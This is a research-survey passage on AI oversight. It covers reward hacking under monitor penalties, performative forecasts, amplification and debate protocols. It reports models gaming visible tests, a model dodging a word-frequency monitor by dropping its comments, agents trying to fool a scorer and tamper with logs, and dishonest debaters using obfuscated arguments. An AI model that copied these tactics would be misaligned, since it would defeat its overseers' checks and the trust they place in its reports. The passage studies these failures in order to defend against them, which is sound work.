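where R is 1 if the visible tests pass and 0 if they fail, ψ is the monitor's suspicion on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets the size of the penalty. An honest failure that raises no suspicion earns 0. A successful shortcut that the monitor detects with certainty earns 1 − λ. If λ is 0.5, the shortcut still earns 0.5, so cheating pays better than failing honestly even when the monitor catches it every time. The results followed this arithmetic. With λ at 0.5, the model cheated in 81% of its passes. With λ at 2 or 10, it cheated in only 1–5%, and the share of attempts that passed honestly rose from 5–8% to 27–32%.

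A monitor based on word frequencies did much worse when used as a penalty in training. At first it separated cheating from honest work well, scoring 0.96. By step 240, its score on the model's own passing solutions had fallen to 0.14, and 46% of those solutions involved cheating again. The model had largely stopped writing comments in its code, and the monitor classified 339 of 344 shortcuts as honest. Jiang and colleagues' own monitor, which was not used in that training run, still flagged 96% of them. They did not test their monitor against deliberate attacks, and the training runs lasted at most 360 steps on a single small model.

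Even without cheating, the visible tests were a flawed measurement. Under the strong penalties, about 30% of attempts passed the visible tests honestly, but only 16–17% also passed the hidden ones. Nearly half of the honest successes were therefore wrong programs that the visible tests had failed to catch, and that even a perfect tampering detector would have approved.

Keeping the measurement out of the system's reach is simpler. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model to submit changes to software. The developers tested each change in a separate environment, so nothing the model had altered in its own workspace could carry over to the tests. They also removed later versions of the code from the project's history, since these could have revealed the answer. Another model then examined the passing solutions for signs of cheating, and any that had passed by cheating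 earned zero reward. But a separate environment does not make the tests more thorough, and the developers also had other models look for solutions that exploited gaps in the tests.

Separation is only as good as the barrier that maintains it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the OpenAI agents involved in the July 2026 hack of the AI company Hugging Face spent days trying to trick an evaluation's scorer into accepting cheats and also tried to tamper with logs.

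### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Even a secure measurement can mislead if the forecast affects what happens. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying exceeds 70%. For one type of patient, the chance of dying is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No forecast for these patients can be accurate, because any forecast above 70% lowers the true chance to 20% and any other forecast leaves it at 90%.

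Suppose developers score the predictor by squared error. If it reports a probability p for an event whose true probability is q, its expected error is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first part measures how wrong the forecast is. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and it remains even when p equals q. In the intensive care unit, the best score comes from a forecast of exactly 70%, the highest forecast that doesn't trigger the extra care. Its expected error is 0.2² + 0.09 = 0.13, compared with more than 0.4 for a forecast just above the threshold. So the best-scoring forecast is wrong, and it leaves the patient with a 90% chance of dying.

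A predictor that learns only from old records has no direct incentive to do this, because its forecasts did not influence those records. Hudson lists several ways the behaviour could still arise. A model might search internally for whichever answer will score best. It might apply habits learned from historical data in a setting where its forecasts have effects. Or developers might keep only the models with the best forecasting records, which favours models whose forecasts happen to make the world more predictable.

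In 2017 Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke described a remedy called a counterfactual oracle, where an oracle is an AI that only answers questions. A device hides a small, random fraction of the oracle's answers from everybody, and the oracle receives a score only for those. Because nobody has read them, the oracle cannot improve its score by influencing readers. In the intensive care unit, a patient whose forecast is hidden gets no extra care, so the oracle scores best by predicting 90%. When the forecast is not hidden, the staff read 90% and provide the extra care.

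The remedy has drawbacks. If the device hides one forecast in a hundred, about ten of every 1,000 patients of this type will go without extra care, and about seven of those ten will die who would otherwise have lived. For rare decisions, there may be too few hidden cases to learn from. The oracle also predicts only what would happen if nobody read its forecast. That is useful as a warning, but it doesn't show the staff which of three treatments to choose.

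Asking for a separate forecast under each possible response helps staff decide whether to give extra care. The predictor gives the chance of death with extra care and the chance without it, and neither figure depends on which response the staff later choose. The responses have to be specific, though. Hudson imagines a diner who asks how much they would enjoy each nearby restaurant without saying what they would order. A low forecast might lead the diner to order something cheap and then not enjoy it, as forecast.

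### Forecasts for actions nobody takes

Forecasting the outcomes of several actions creates a new problem, because people carry out only one action and can check only its forecast. Suppose action A succeeds with probability 0.6 and action B with probability 0.1, and people take whichever has the better forecast. If the predictor reports both probabilities accurately, people take A, and the expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If it reports 0.05 for A and 0.1 for B, they take B, and the expected squared error is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The predictor therefore gets a better score by understating A's chance of success. People don't discover this, because they never try A and the forecast for B is accurate.

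The same incentive exists in the intensive care unit. Patients have a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it, so the outcome is easier to predict without extra care. The predictor therefore scores better if it claims that extra care would make things worse. Hudson cites a 2010 proof by Othman and Sandholm that no scoring rule for a single predictor can remove this incentive if the rule treats all outcomes alike and people always take the action that looks best.

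People could sometimes take a different action. Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 that a predictor can't gain by misreporting if people choose partly at random and every action has some chance of selection. When people take an action that had only a 1% chance, they multiply the prediction's score by 100 to make up for the action's rarity, so the predictor gains nothing by making one action more likely than another. But people would occasionally have to take actions they expected to be terrible. They could make such actions extremely rare, but then the predictor would need an enormous number of decisions to learn from.

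Another method, from Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020), lets the expert choose the action and rewards it in proportion to how good the result is. People must then give every result a numerical score, and Hudson points out that this can fail if the result changes what people value or what they can report. The method is also outcome-based training, which separating prediction from judgement was supposed to avoid.

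Hudson's own solution is to set two or more predictors against each other. With two, each one's score is its own accuracy minus the other's. If the action taken has a true success probability of q and the predictors report p₁ and p₂, the first predictor's expected score is

(p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)².

The term q(1 − q) has cancelled out. Both predictors face the same unpredictability, so neither gains when people choose a more predictable action.

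The decision maker also needs a rule for disagreements, and believing the more favourable forecast for each action works. Suppose A's true chance of success is 0.6 but both predictors report 0.05, so people are about to take B. Each predictor has an expected score of 0. If one changed its report for A to 0.6, people would take A. That predictor's expected score would rise to (0.05 − 0.6)², or about 0.30, and the other's would fall by the same amount. Exaggerating also lowers a predictor's score. A predictor that reports a 0.9 chance of success for B when the true chance is 0.1 gets B chosen, but its expected score against an honest rival is −0.64. Hudson proves that in every stable outcome people take the action they would most prefer if they knew the truth, and that among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum scoring of this kind can achieve this.

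The guarantee is weaker for the actions people reject. Both predictors could report 0.02 for B instead of 0.1 and lose nothing, since nobody will take B either way. That may not matter to someone who only wants the best action, but it could mislead a judge who learns from the whole list of forecasts. Hudson shows that choosing at random among the actions people would be willing to take restores the incentive to be honest about all of them, without requiring anyone to risk a disastrous action.

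Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated user with random preferences acted on the forecasts. The training deliberately rewarded predictors for any effect they had on the user's choice. Without the zero-sum score, the predictors became very accurate about whichever action the user took, but their accuracy across all eight actions improved briefly and then fell sharply. The user's results stopped improving at about that point. With the zero-sum score, accuracy across all actions and the user's results both kept improving.

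In a second experiment, Hudson started with predictors that had already learned to steer. One version of zero-sum training took two slightly different forecasts from a single model and scored them against each other. This version removed the steering faster and more completely than just taking away the reward for it.

The experiments involved only eight actions in an invented world, which is much simpler than choosing between hospital protocols. Hudson says that tests in more complex settings, ideally with real data, are still needed. The proofs also assume that all predictors have the same information. The scoring formula suggests that unequal information could give a predictor an incentive to steer people's choices. If it has information that its rival is badly wrong about action B but only slightly wrong about action A, its expected score is higher when people take B. The two forecasts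 in the experiments differed somewhat and dishonesty did not return, but larger differences in information could have different effects.

Honest forecasts can also mislead because a model trained on records learns which results tend to accompany an action, and the action may not cause them. Hospitals adopt emergency measures during emergencies, so a model might forecast many deaths for a hospital that adopts them. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model asked to suppose that Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. With little information about him, the model might infer that he has gone home to his family, but if it has data showing that he grew up in the Bay Area, it might infer an earthquake. Data from randomised trials would help, because in a trial the choice of action carries no information about the circumstances.

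Joint scoring also makes it easier to run the kind of search that favours actions that falsify the reading. A decision maker using Hudson's method could find the favourite among ten million actions in about 24 comparisons, by repeatedly splitting the actions in half and keeping the preferred half. The scoring rule rewards predictors for forecasting the reading correctly, so two honest predictors competing over the vault would both correctly forecast a flawless video of the diamond.

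## Judging actions through amplification

The vault's owner can't tell where the diamond is from a forecast that the video will look flawless, even if the forecast is honest. The judge has to find that out, and amplification helps by dividing the question "is this action good?" among AI assistants.

### Splitting the question

Ought calls the general idea factored cognition, which means reducing a long task to short ones that each make sense on their own. In the hospital, a judge comparing protocols B and C might split the question like this:

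- Is protocol C better for patients than B?
  - How many patients will this hospital readmit? *Outcome predictor: 40 per 1,000 under C, 90 under B.*
  - Which patients does C treat differently? *Assistant: frail patients, who go to care homes.*
    - Where do the care homes send residents who relapse? *Assistant: to another hospital.*
    - How many of our patients will that hospital admit? *Outcome predictor: 110 per 1,000 under C, none under B.*

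The judge adds up the forecasts, gets 150 for C and 90 for B, and gives C a low rating. The second forecast was not on the hospital's original list of measurements. Unlike a proposer, the judge can safely add it, but has to request it for every protocol.

The assistant who looks up where the care homes send people needs to read only the homes' contracts, not the rest of the protocol. A judge can therefore rate a plan too long for any one person to read, as long as each question depends on only a small part of it.

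Combining the answers to subquestions often requires a value judgement. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a judge who compares two designs for a public transport system. Data on how such systems turn out takes ten years to arrive, so the judge asks instead about usefulness, cost and risks, and splits each of these into smaller questions, such as how common delays will be. Somebody then has to decide how many delays a cheaper system is worth.

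### Training a model to answer at once

Building a tree for every decision would be slow, so Christiano and colleagues use the trees to train a model. They write H for a human expert, X for the model, and Amplify^H(X) for H working with several copies of X. H thinks of a subquestion, a copy of X answers it, and H uses that answer to think of the next subquestion. After a fixed number of subquestions, H answers the original question.

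X then learns to produce the same answer from the question alone. This step is called distillation. Afterwards H works with the improved X, and the two steps repeat:

Xₙ₊₁ ≈ Amplify^H(Xₙ).

At first X answers at random, so H gets no useful help and can answer only easy questions. X learns to copy those answers. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones for X to answer. X learns to copy H's answers to the harder questions too, and the process repeats. If all goes well, X ends up approximating a very large team of copies of H, and it can rate protocol C in a single step.

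To save the expert's time, a second model learns to imitate how H chooses subquestions and combines answers. This should take far fewer examples than learning to answer whole questions.

In this loop, the way H combines the pieces alone determines what counts as a good answer, and X is never rewarded for a measured result. The ratings X learns to give are therefore still action feedback. The outcome predictors at the ends of the branches are trained separately.

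### What a large tree costs

Suppose every question has five subquestions and the tree goes down four levels. The number of calls to assistants below the root is

5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780.

A person would have to coordinate the root and the 155 other questions that have subquestions. At ten minutes each, rating one action would take 26 hours. Debate takes less work because it follows only the branch of such a tree on which two AI systems disagree. Distillation also reduces the work, because H needs only five answers per question in each round. The first round trains X to answer as H would alone, and four more rounds train it to answer as the full tree would.

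Errors are a more serious problem. If all 780 calls have to be right, and each is right 99% of the time independently of the others, the whole tree has a 0.99⁷⁸⁰, or about 0.04%, chance of being right.

Asking each question several times makes an enormous difference. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, put each question to a model repeatedly until one answer leads every other by k votes. If a single vote is right with probability p, and wrong votes all go to the same rival answer, then s questions all come out right with probability

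(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

With p at 0.99 and s at 780, this gives:

| Lead required | Chance that every answer is right | Expected calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no repetition) | 0.04% | 780 |
| 2 | 92% | about 1,590 |
| 3 | 99.9% | about 2,390 |

Tripling the work therefore turns near-certain failure into near-certain success. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of questions, so a much larger tree needs only a few more votes per question.

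Meyerson and colleagues tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a separate call of a small language model, required the winning answer to lead by three votes, and discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted. The system made every move correctly. But every prompt included the strategy, so the models only had to carry it out. A judge rating a hospital protocol has no such instructions, and two good answers to "could this harm patients?" will rarely match word for word, which makes votes harder to count.

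Voting also requires different copies to make different mistakes. Suppose every copy gives the same wrong answer to 0.5% of questions. However many votes the judge collects, the chance of getting all 780 right is at most 0.995⁷⁸⁰, or about 2%. Copies of one model are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Even in the Hanoi experiment, where most steps were nearly identical, one move took 18 rounds of voting for no obvious reason.

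In practice, not every answer has to be right for the judge to decide correctly. If the predictor had put admissions to the other hospital at 100 per 1,000 instead of 110, the judge would still have rejected C. Judges can also compare answers. If the hospital discharges 1,000 patients and the assistants can account for only 890, someone should find out what happened to the other 110. Such comparisons can catch an error that all the copies share, but only if it leads to a contradiction. If an assistant wrongly reported that the care homes send residents back to the first hospital, that answer would contradict nothing else in the tree, and the judge would approve C.

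### Whether the question can be split

Amplification assumes that a person coordinating several copies of a model can do better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues deliberately keep this assumption weak. If ten copies together do 10% better than one, the model can still learn from them. They compare the arrangement to an organisation, which often outperforms its individual members even though, unlike copies of one model, those members have conflicting interests.

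The comparison with an organisation offers limited reassurance, because an organisation's members spend years learning their trade and can talk to one another, while an assistant with one subquestion knows little about the rest of the problem. A series of small improvements can also level off well below the standard the judge needs.

Much of what experts know may be impossible to split into smaller questions. A nurse with thirty years of experience can look at a patient and sense that something is wrong without being able to say what. That ability comes from seeing thousands of earlier patients, and it is hard to think of a list of short questions that would reproduce it. Neural networks also learn much of what they can do from patterns across huge numbers of examples. Ought, which favours splitting tasks up, admits that the history of machine learning supports this objection. Networks trained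 end to end replaced earlier vision and language programs that had more structured designs, and did much better.

Some of this knowledge can enter the tree through its leaves. The assistants are neural networks, so a judge can ask one whether a patient looks ill and treat the answer as one consideration among several. If the intuition concerns something measurable, an outcome predictor can learn it from records. For example, it can learn to forecast which patients will need intensive care within a day, and people can check those forecasts. Another proposal, imitative generalisation, would try to write learned patterns down in a form people can read and judge.

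Christiano and colleagues also point out that the distilled model doesn't have to reason the way the tree does. They accept that solving the parts of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than considering the whole, and they let the model find its own shortcuts. This answers the complaint that trees are slow, but it doesn't help with missing knowledge. The model learns from the tree's answers, and if those leave out what the nurse senses, training doesn't teach the model to include it.

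The replies work best for intuitions about things that somebody will soon measure. They are much weaker for questions such as whether a line of research is promising, where an expert may judge well without being able to explain why, and the result may take twenty years to arrive.

In the first experiments, Christiano and colleagues avoided this difficulty by choosing five artificial tasks with obvious ways to split them. In one, the model is given a rule that rearranges 64 items and has to work out where an item ends up after up to 63 applications. To find its position after 40, one can ask where it is after 20 and then where 20 more would take it. A short program, rather than a person, did the splitting. Across the tasks, training called this program between 6,000 and 24,000 times, whereas ordinary training on correct answers required tens of millions of examples. Amplification learned almost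 as quickly as ordinary training, but used about twice as much computation per question. The experiments showed that the training loop can work without anyone supplying correct answers to the full questions, but Christiano and colleagues say the results do not show whether people can split up real problems.

In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) at Ought tested task decomposition on real problems. They started with a simple way of splitting a task, ran it on examples with known answers, traced each failure to the step that caused it, and improved that step. Accuracy rose from 25% to 65% for describing the placebo in a medical trial, from 53% to 70% for judging whether participants had kept to their treatment, and from 38% to 69% for answering questions about papers on language processing. The developers had the correct answers throughout and could use them to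 find mistakes, but a judge rating a new kind of action would not have them.

More recent systems leave the splitting to the model. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, let a model write code that divides up a long input and calls a model on the parts, and those calls can divide their parts again. On one test the answer depends on nearly every pair of entries in a long list. GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 when it simply read the list, and its score rose steadily as it was able to split the task more deeply. Qwen3-Coder, a weaker model, did worse with every extra level on questions about computer code:

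| | No sub-calls | One level | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, pairs of entries | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, questions about code | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |

According to Zhang and colleagues, the weaker model does worse as depth increases because programming errors multiply when every sub-call writes its own code. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction with two other models, reports redundant sub-calls, badly formatted answers and sharply higher costs.

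How a model splits a problem matters at least as much as how deeply it splits it. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% directly and 50.6% when it could split them up, but its score on the mathematics problems fell from 26% to 5.6%. When Zhang and colleagues added hints about how to split the problems, the overall score rose to 65.6% and the mathematics score to 32%. These hints relied on people already knowing a good way to divide the work.

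Training could make models better at choosing subtasks, but it is hard to know what to reward. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) observes that rewarding a system for solving its subtasks doesn't show whether they were the right ones to create. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train models to delegate, mostly on problems whose parts are smaller versions of the whole. The subtasks in the hospital tree differ in kind. Reading a care home's contract has little in common with forecasting admissions, and the judge has to realise that both are relevant.

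Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had GPT-5-mini split each problem into subtasks, about nine on average, and pass the ones it was unsure of to people. Compared with people working unaided, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and 10 points on factual questions that required a web search, but fell by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions. It didn't change on three datasets about detecting deception. Given a conversation about gardening in which the AI might be acting suspiciously, the model produced subtasks about gardening, and nobody was asked whether the AI was deceptive. The study used this method on only 191 problems, so the figures for individual subjects are rough. The failure on deception is still worrying, because a judge of AI proposals most needs help detecting deception.

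### Whether people judge the pieces correctly

Well-chosen subquestions don't help if the judge accepts wrong answers to them. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied this problem at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 AI-written sentences. Their assistant split each sentence into factual claims, searched for evidence on each claim and gave a verdict. On its own, it judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of people working without it. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, people were more accurate, judging 71.3% correctly compared with the assistant's 60.5%.

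Jain and colleagues got their best overall accuracy, 91.3%, by keeping the assistant's confident verdicts and sending the other sentences to people, who saw the evidence it had found but not its conclusions. When people also saw the assistant's verdict and confidence, they relied on it too much. The benefit of showing only the evidence disappeared as people gained practice, so help that works at first may need replacing later.

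A larger study found the same over-reliance in a method much closer to amplification. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 problems, including whether an AI was being deceptive and whether its planned actions were unsafe. An AI assistant stated the overall objective, explained how each subtask contributed to it, and filled in the answers it was confident about. With its help, people's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%. But on problems that the AI model got wrong when working alone, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

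People with the assistant tended to repeat the model's mistakes, which a human judge is there to catch. On one dataset, the assistant had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its answers instead of working out their own. Their accuracy on detailed plans that really were unsafe fell from 89.7% without the assistant to 84.9% with it. Shi and colleagues caution that the comparison was not a controlled experiment, so something other than the assistance may explain part of the difference.

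This also affects the error calculation, because if people come to share the assistant's mistakes, having a person check an answer adds little more than having another copy of the model check it. To reduce this risk, judges could answer before seeing the assistant's answer, or see only the evidence. Both take more time, but in the larger study extra time did not consistently make people more accurate.

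The judge also has to combine the answers to the subquestions correctly. Reppert and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Press and colleagues that when language models answered every subquestion correctly, they still got the overall question wrong about 40% of the time. Models have improved a lot since then, but a tree of correct answers still doesn't guarantee a correct rating.

### Whether the trained model keeps the answer

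Distillation relies on the model's quick answer matching the one the tree would have given. In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, the model was always somewhat less accurate than the combined system it was copying, and it lost a little more accuracy with each extra level of difficulty. The match also depends on training questions that cover the subquestions as well as the questions people care about, and for real decisions somebody would have to work out which questions to include.

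The distilled model gives a rating without the reasoning behind it, so people can't check the branches for a mistake. They can still build the full tree for a sample of actions and compare its ratings with the model's. Hubinger describes a version in which a person with access to the model also oversees it during training, whenever there is a change in the system it is learning to imitate.

Occasional checks work well for common errors but often miss rare ones. If the model wrongly approved one action in 100, a random sample of 300 would include at least one such action 95% of the time. If it wrongly approved one in 10,000, the same sample would have only a 3% chance of including one. A search through 10,000 candidates, however, would probably find one and, as with falsified readings, tend to pick it. It therefore makes sense to build the full tree for the winning action before anyone carries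 it out. That takes 780 calls without repetition, compared with 7.8 million for every candidate.

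## Judging actions through debate

Most of the 780 calls used to produce a single rating go to questions that nobody disputes. Debate avoids this work because the judge has to settle only the point on which two AI systems finally disagree.

### How a debate runs

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two AI systems each state an answer to a question, or propose an action, and then take turns making short statements. When they reach a limit, a human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each system for winning, and one can win only if the other loses. The systems choose their own answers, so both may give the same one, and neither has to defend a falsehood.

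When a debate is about what to do, each system can propose an action and criticise the other's proposal. On the AXRP podcast in 2021, the researcher Beth Barnes gave the example of two models that each suggest a travel destination. Alternatively, one system can propose an action while the other argues against it. A task with a series of actions needs a separate debate for each, because the best next action depends on what happened after the last one.

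Irving and colleagues also use a holiday as their example. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge might change their mind after every statement, so the debate continues until one side has no reply that could change it. Alice loses if she abandons Alaska halfway through and suggests Hawaii, because the debate has to stay on a single line of argument.

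In the hospital, one system might propose protocol C and the other protocol B. C's advocate cites the forecast of 4% readmissions. B's advocate replies that the care homes send relapsing patients to another hospital, and C's advocate denies this. The dispute has narrowed from two long protocols to one clause in the homes' contracts, which the judge can read in a minute.

Either side can also cite a forecast. B's advocate might claim that the other hospital will admit 110 of every 1,000 patients under C. The judge can query the outcome predictor directly, so neither side can misquote its forecast. If the hospital later tries C on a few patients, the other hospital's records will show whether the forecast was right. But the judge picks the winner before those results arrive, so the verdict is still action feedback.

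### One path through a large argument

If every claim in an argument rests on two others, to a depth of 20, the argument has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, claims at the bottom. At one minute each, a judge would need about two years without a break to check them all. A debate follows one path of 20 steps, which takes 20 minutes at the same rate.

One path can be good evidence about the whole argument if a capable opponent chooses it. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting prime numbers. There are 78,498 primes below a million. If a debater claims there are 78,499, the opponent asks how many are in each half of the range. The true counts are 41,538 and 36,960, so the liar has to exaggerate at least one of them to reach the false total. If the liar gives 36,961 for the upper half, the opponent picks that half and asks for the counts in its two halves. After 20 such steps they are arguing about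 whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to check the addition at each step and whether that number is prime. If the first debater had answered truthfully throughout, the opponent would have found no false half to pick.

The method therefore depends on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim, which could be true for only some kinds of question.

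### The PSPACE result

Irving and colleagues proved that a polynomial-time judge can decide any question in PSPACE when both debaters play optimally. A polynomial-time judge does an amount of work that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length n, such as n² or n³. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with memory that grows no faster than such a power, however long it takes. It can take very long, since a machine with just 100 bits of memory can pass through 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, states before repeating one. For example, PSPACE includes the question of whether the first player can force a win from a given Go position, if the game has a suitable limit on the number of moves.

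The proof treats a debate as a game of this kind. Let H be the judge's procedure, which returns 1 if it accepts a case and 0 if it rejects it. Without help, the judge can decide only whether H(q) = 1 for a question q. If an AI supplies some evidence x, the judge can accept any answer for which convincing evidence exists. If an opponent can then give any reply y, the condition becomes

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

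which means that there is some x that convinces the judge whatever the opponent replies. Every further pair of moves adds another "there is" and another "for every". When the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, formulas like this cover all of PSPACE.

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and always make the best move, that the question is precise, and that the judge applies H without mistakes. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to answer everything in PSPACE. The result gives a reason to hope that a judge of modest ability can supervise a much more capable system.

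A human judge may fall well short of H. People tend to accept arguments for things they already believe, so an opponent may be unable to convince the judge that an opening statement is false. Irving and colleagues also imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics that the judge has never studied. The debate would end at a single inference full of unfamiliar terms. A person can sometimes check such an inference without knowing what the terms mean, but Irving and colleagues leave open whether people can do this reliably.

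Debates about actions are also difficult because the results of most actions depend partly on chance. Halving an argument works well when a process can unfold in only one way. But a debater describing how a plan will unfold over 50 weeks could include a lucky event in each week, each with a 30% chance of happening. No single week would look implausible, but the chance of all 50 events happening is less than one in 10²⁶. Irving and colleagues know of no general way to catch this. If the dispute is about something measurable, though, an outcome predictor can forecast the final figure, and the judge doesn't need the week-by-week story.

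### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the prime-counting debate, the opponent had to know which half of the count was false. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported what can happen when the opponent doesn't know. They held debates about physics questions, with people as debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters used several tricks, such as making ambiguous statements and deciding later what they had meant. Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to counter these tricks. Under one new rule for AI debaters, a copy of each system is saved when it makes a statement, so that the opponent can ask the copy what the statement meant. Because the copy doesn't know how the debate continued, it can't easily choose a convenient meaning.

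They found no remedy for obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a few flaws that neither side can locate. Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no factors below some number X and none above X, and therefore no factors at all. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but cannot say which without making progress on finding the factors, which is far beyond their ability.

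An honest debater might be able to explain this trick to the judge, but the tricks in the physics debates were harder to recognise. To build an argument of that kind, a dishonest debater picks claims that would support their answer, sound reasonable and each have about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. With ten independent claims, the chance that all are true is only 1 in 1,024. The argument almost certainly contains a falsehood, but even the debater may not know where. Checking at random doesn't help much. If one claim in a million is false, a random path of 20 steps finds it about one time in a million.

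The judge can't reject every long argument in which the opponent suspects a flaw but can't find it, because a dishonest opponent can claim to suspect one in an honest argument too. Two honest arguments from the physics debates had about 30 claims each when less than half of each had been written out. Small doubts accumulate as they do in an amplification tree, so a judge who is independently 99% sure of each of 60 necessary claims should be only 55% sure of the conclusion.

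C's advocate could defend the protocol with a thousand-step account of how drug timings, ward moves and follow-up calls interact. If one of those steps is false and B's advocate can't identify it, the debate looks much the same to the judge as it would if C worked.

Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no supporting argument short or robust enough for a judge to verify through debate. An expert, like the experienced nurse, may be right without being able to give reasons that a layperson could check.

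### Writing out the whole argument

One reply is to stop breaking claims into parts that nobody has examined. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces a form of debate in which the first system writes out its whole argument in steps that a person could judge. The second system reads the argument and points to one mistake, and the judge checks only that step. The second system can find any flaw because it can examine every step using only slightly more computation than it took to produce the argument.

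Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the honest side can win with this modest amount of computation, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computation. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument. Their proof covers the case where an AI proposes a plan and argues that it will have the desired result. It also allows steps that depend on outside information, including camera or other sensor readings, so an argument about an action can use measurements as well as human opinion.

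In one example, a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn. One AI searches for studies, discards those with clear flaws in their methods and combines the rest. Suppose it estimates that 75% of human raters would call a certain study flawed, and the other AI disputes this. The judge then asks some raters, and the first AI wins if the share who call the study flawed is close enough to 75%.

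In a long argument, small errors in such percentages can add up. The theorem therefore requires that, for some number K, the probability of the final answer is wrong by less than Kδ whenever no single probability is wrong by more than δ. The number of human judgements then grows with K² and does not depend on the argument's length. Even with K = 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million judgements of the disputed step, and the protocol reaches the right verdict at least 60% of the time. Repeating the protocol raises that percentage. A practical version would have to use far fewer judgements and accept a weaker guarantee.

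The main drawback is that somebody has to produce the full argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI may reach its answer by a fairly short computation whose human-readable version is far too long to write out. If the length of the readable version is the square of the computation's, a million-step computation becomes a trillion-step argument. The theorem also assumes that both systems can predict human judgements very accurately and that those judgements are sound.

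*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops protocols for the same kind of computation with only one AI, so that no opponent is necessary.

### Asking the opponent for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to breaking claims into parts but changes the opponent's job. One system, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to state how likely each subclaim is to be true, not find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong, says whether the figure is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim further. After the last split, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true. In each round, the prover earns a reward if it was right about the direction of the estimator's error, and the reward is larger when the error is larger.

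A dishonest prover might make a claim that rests on ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false. Neither the prover nor the estimator can identify the false one. The estimator reports that the main claim is false and gives each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. The prover can try to show that one of these estimates is badly wrong, but nine times out of ten it picks a true subclaim, for which the estimate was off by only ten percentage points. The prover therefore gains little, and the estimator wins without finding the false subclaim.

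An estimator can use the same tactic against an honest prover. Even if all ten subclaims are true, it can assume that exactly one is false and give each a 10% chance of being the false one. It is then completely wrong about the main claim but only slightly wrong about each subclaim. To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require honest arguments to be stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. An argument that needs all ten subclaims has a ρ of 10, and a lower ρ means the argument is more robust.

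Their example is the question of whether most studies of a drug show that it works. If a share f of the studies are positive, and f is more than half, then

ρ = f / (f − ½).

| Share of studies that are positive | ρ |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2 |
| 67% | 4 |
| 55% | 11 |

If two-thirds of the studies are positive, a quarter of those would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. The conclusion is much more fragile when only 55% are positive.

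Under the theorem, an honest prover can secure a positive reward against any estimator if it can answer all the subclaims and has a stable way of splitting the problem. For any dishonest prover, some estimator does well on average with a comparable amount of computation, even if the argument is unstable and full of obscure subclaims. Stability therefore affects how many true claims can win, but a dishonest prover cannot reliably gain from an unstable argument, because the protocol rejects unstable arguments whether they are true or false.

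At the hospital, B might win because a dozen trials support it, and most of them would have to be wrong to change the conclusion. A correct argument for C that depended on an exact combination of timings, ward moves and calls would lose, even if both systems could predict that C would work.

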